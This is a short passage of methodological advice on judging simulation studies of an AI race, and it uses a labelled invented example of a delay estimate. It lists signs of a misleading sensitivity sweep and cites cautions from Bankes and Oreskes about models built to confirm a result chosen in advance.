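For the invented experiment, the main claim could read: "In our simulator, a 5% limit on research delayed the first arrival by 16 months on average when the foreign rival was weak and by 3.5 months when it was strong. We have not tested other progress models."

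Even readers who can't run the code can spot some signs of a misleading sweep, such as a single projected delay with no conditions attached, or a very narrow margin of error from thousands of runs of one equation. Bankes also distrusts analysts who try a handful of variations on a complex model and call that a sensitivity analysis. He warns that modellers tend to give the most detail to whatever is easiest to model, which in an AI race would probably be chips rather than politics. Readers should also find out what result the sponsor wanted before the first run. Oreskes and colleagues advise scientists to be suspicious when someone asks them to use a model to confirm a result chosen in advance.
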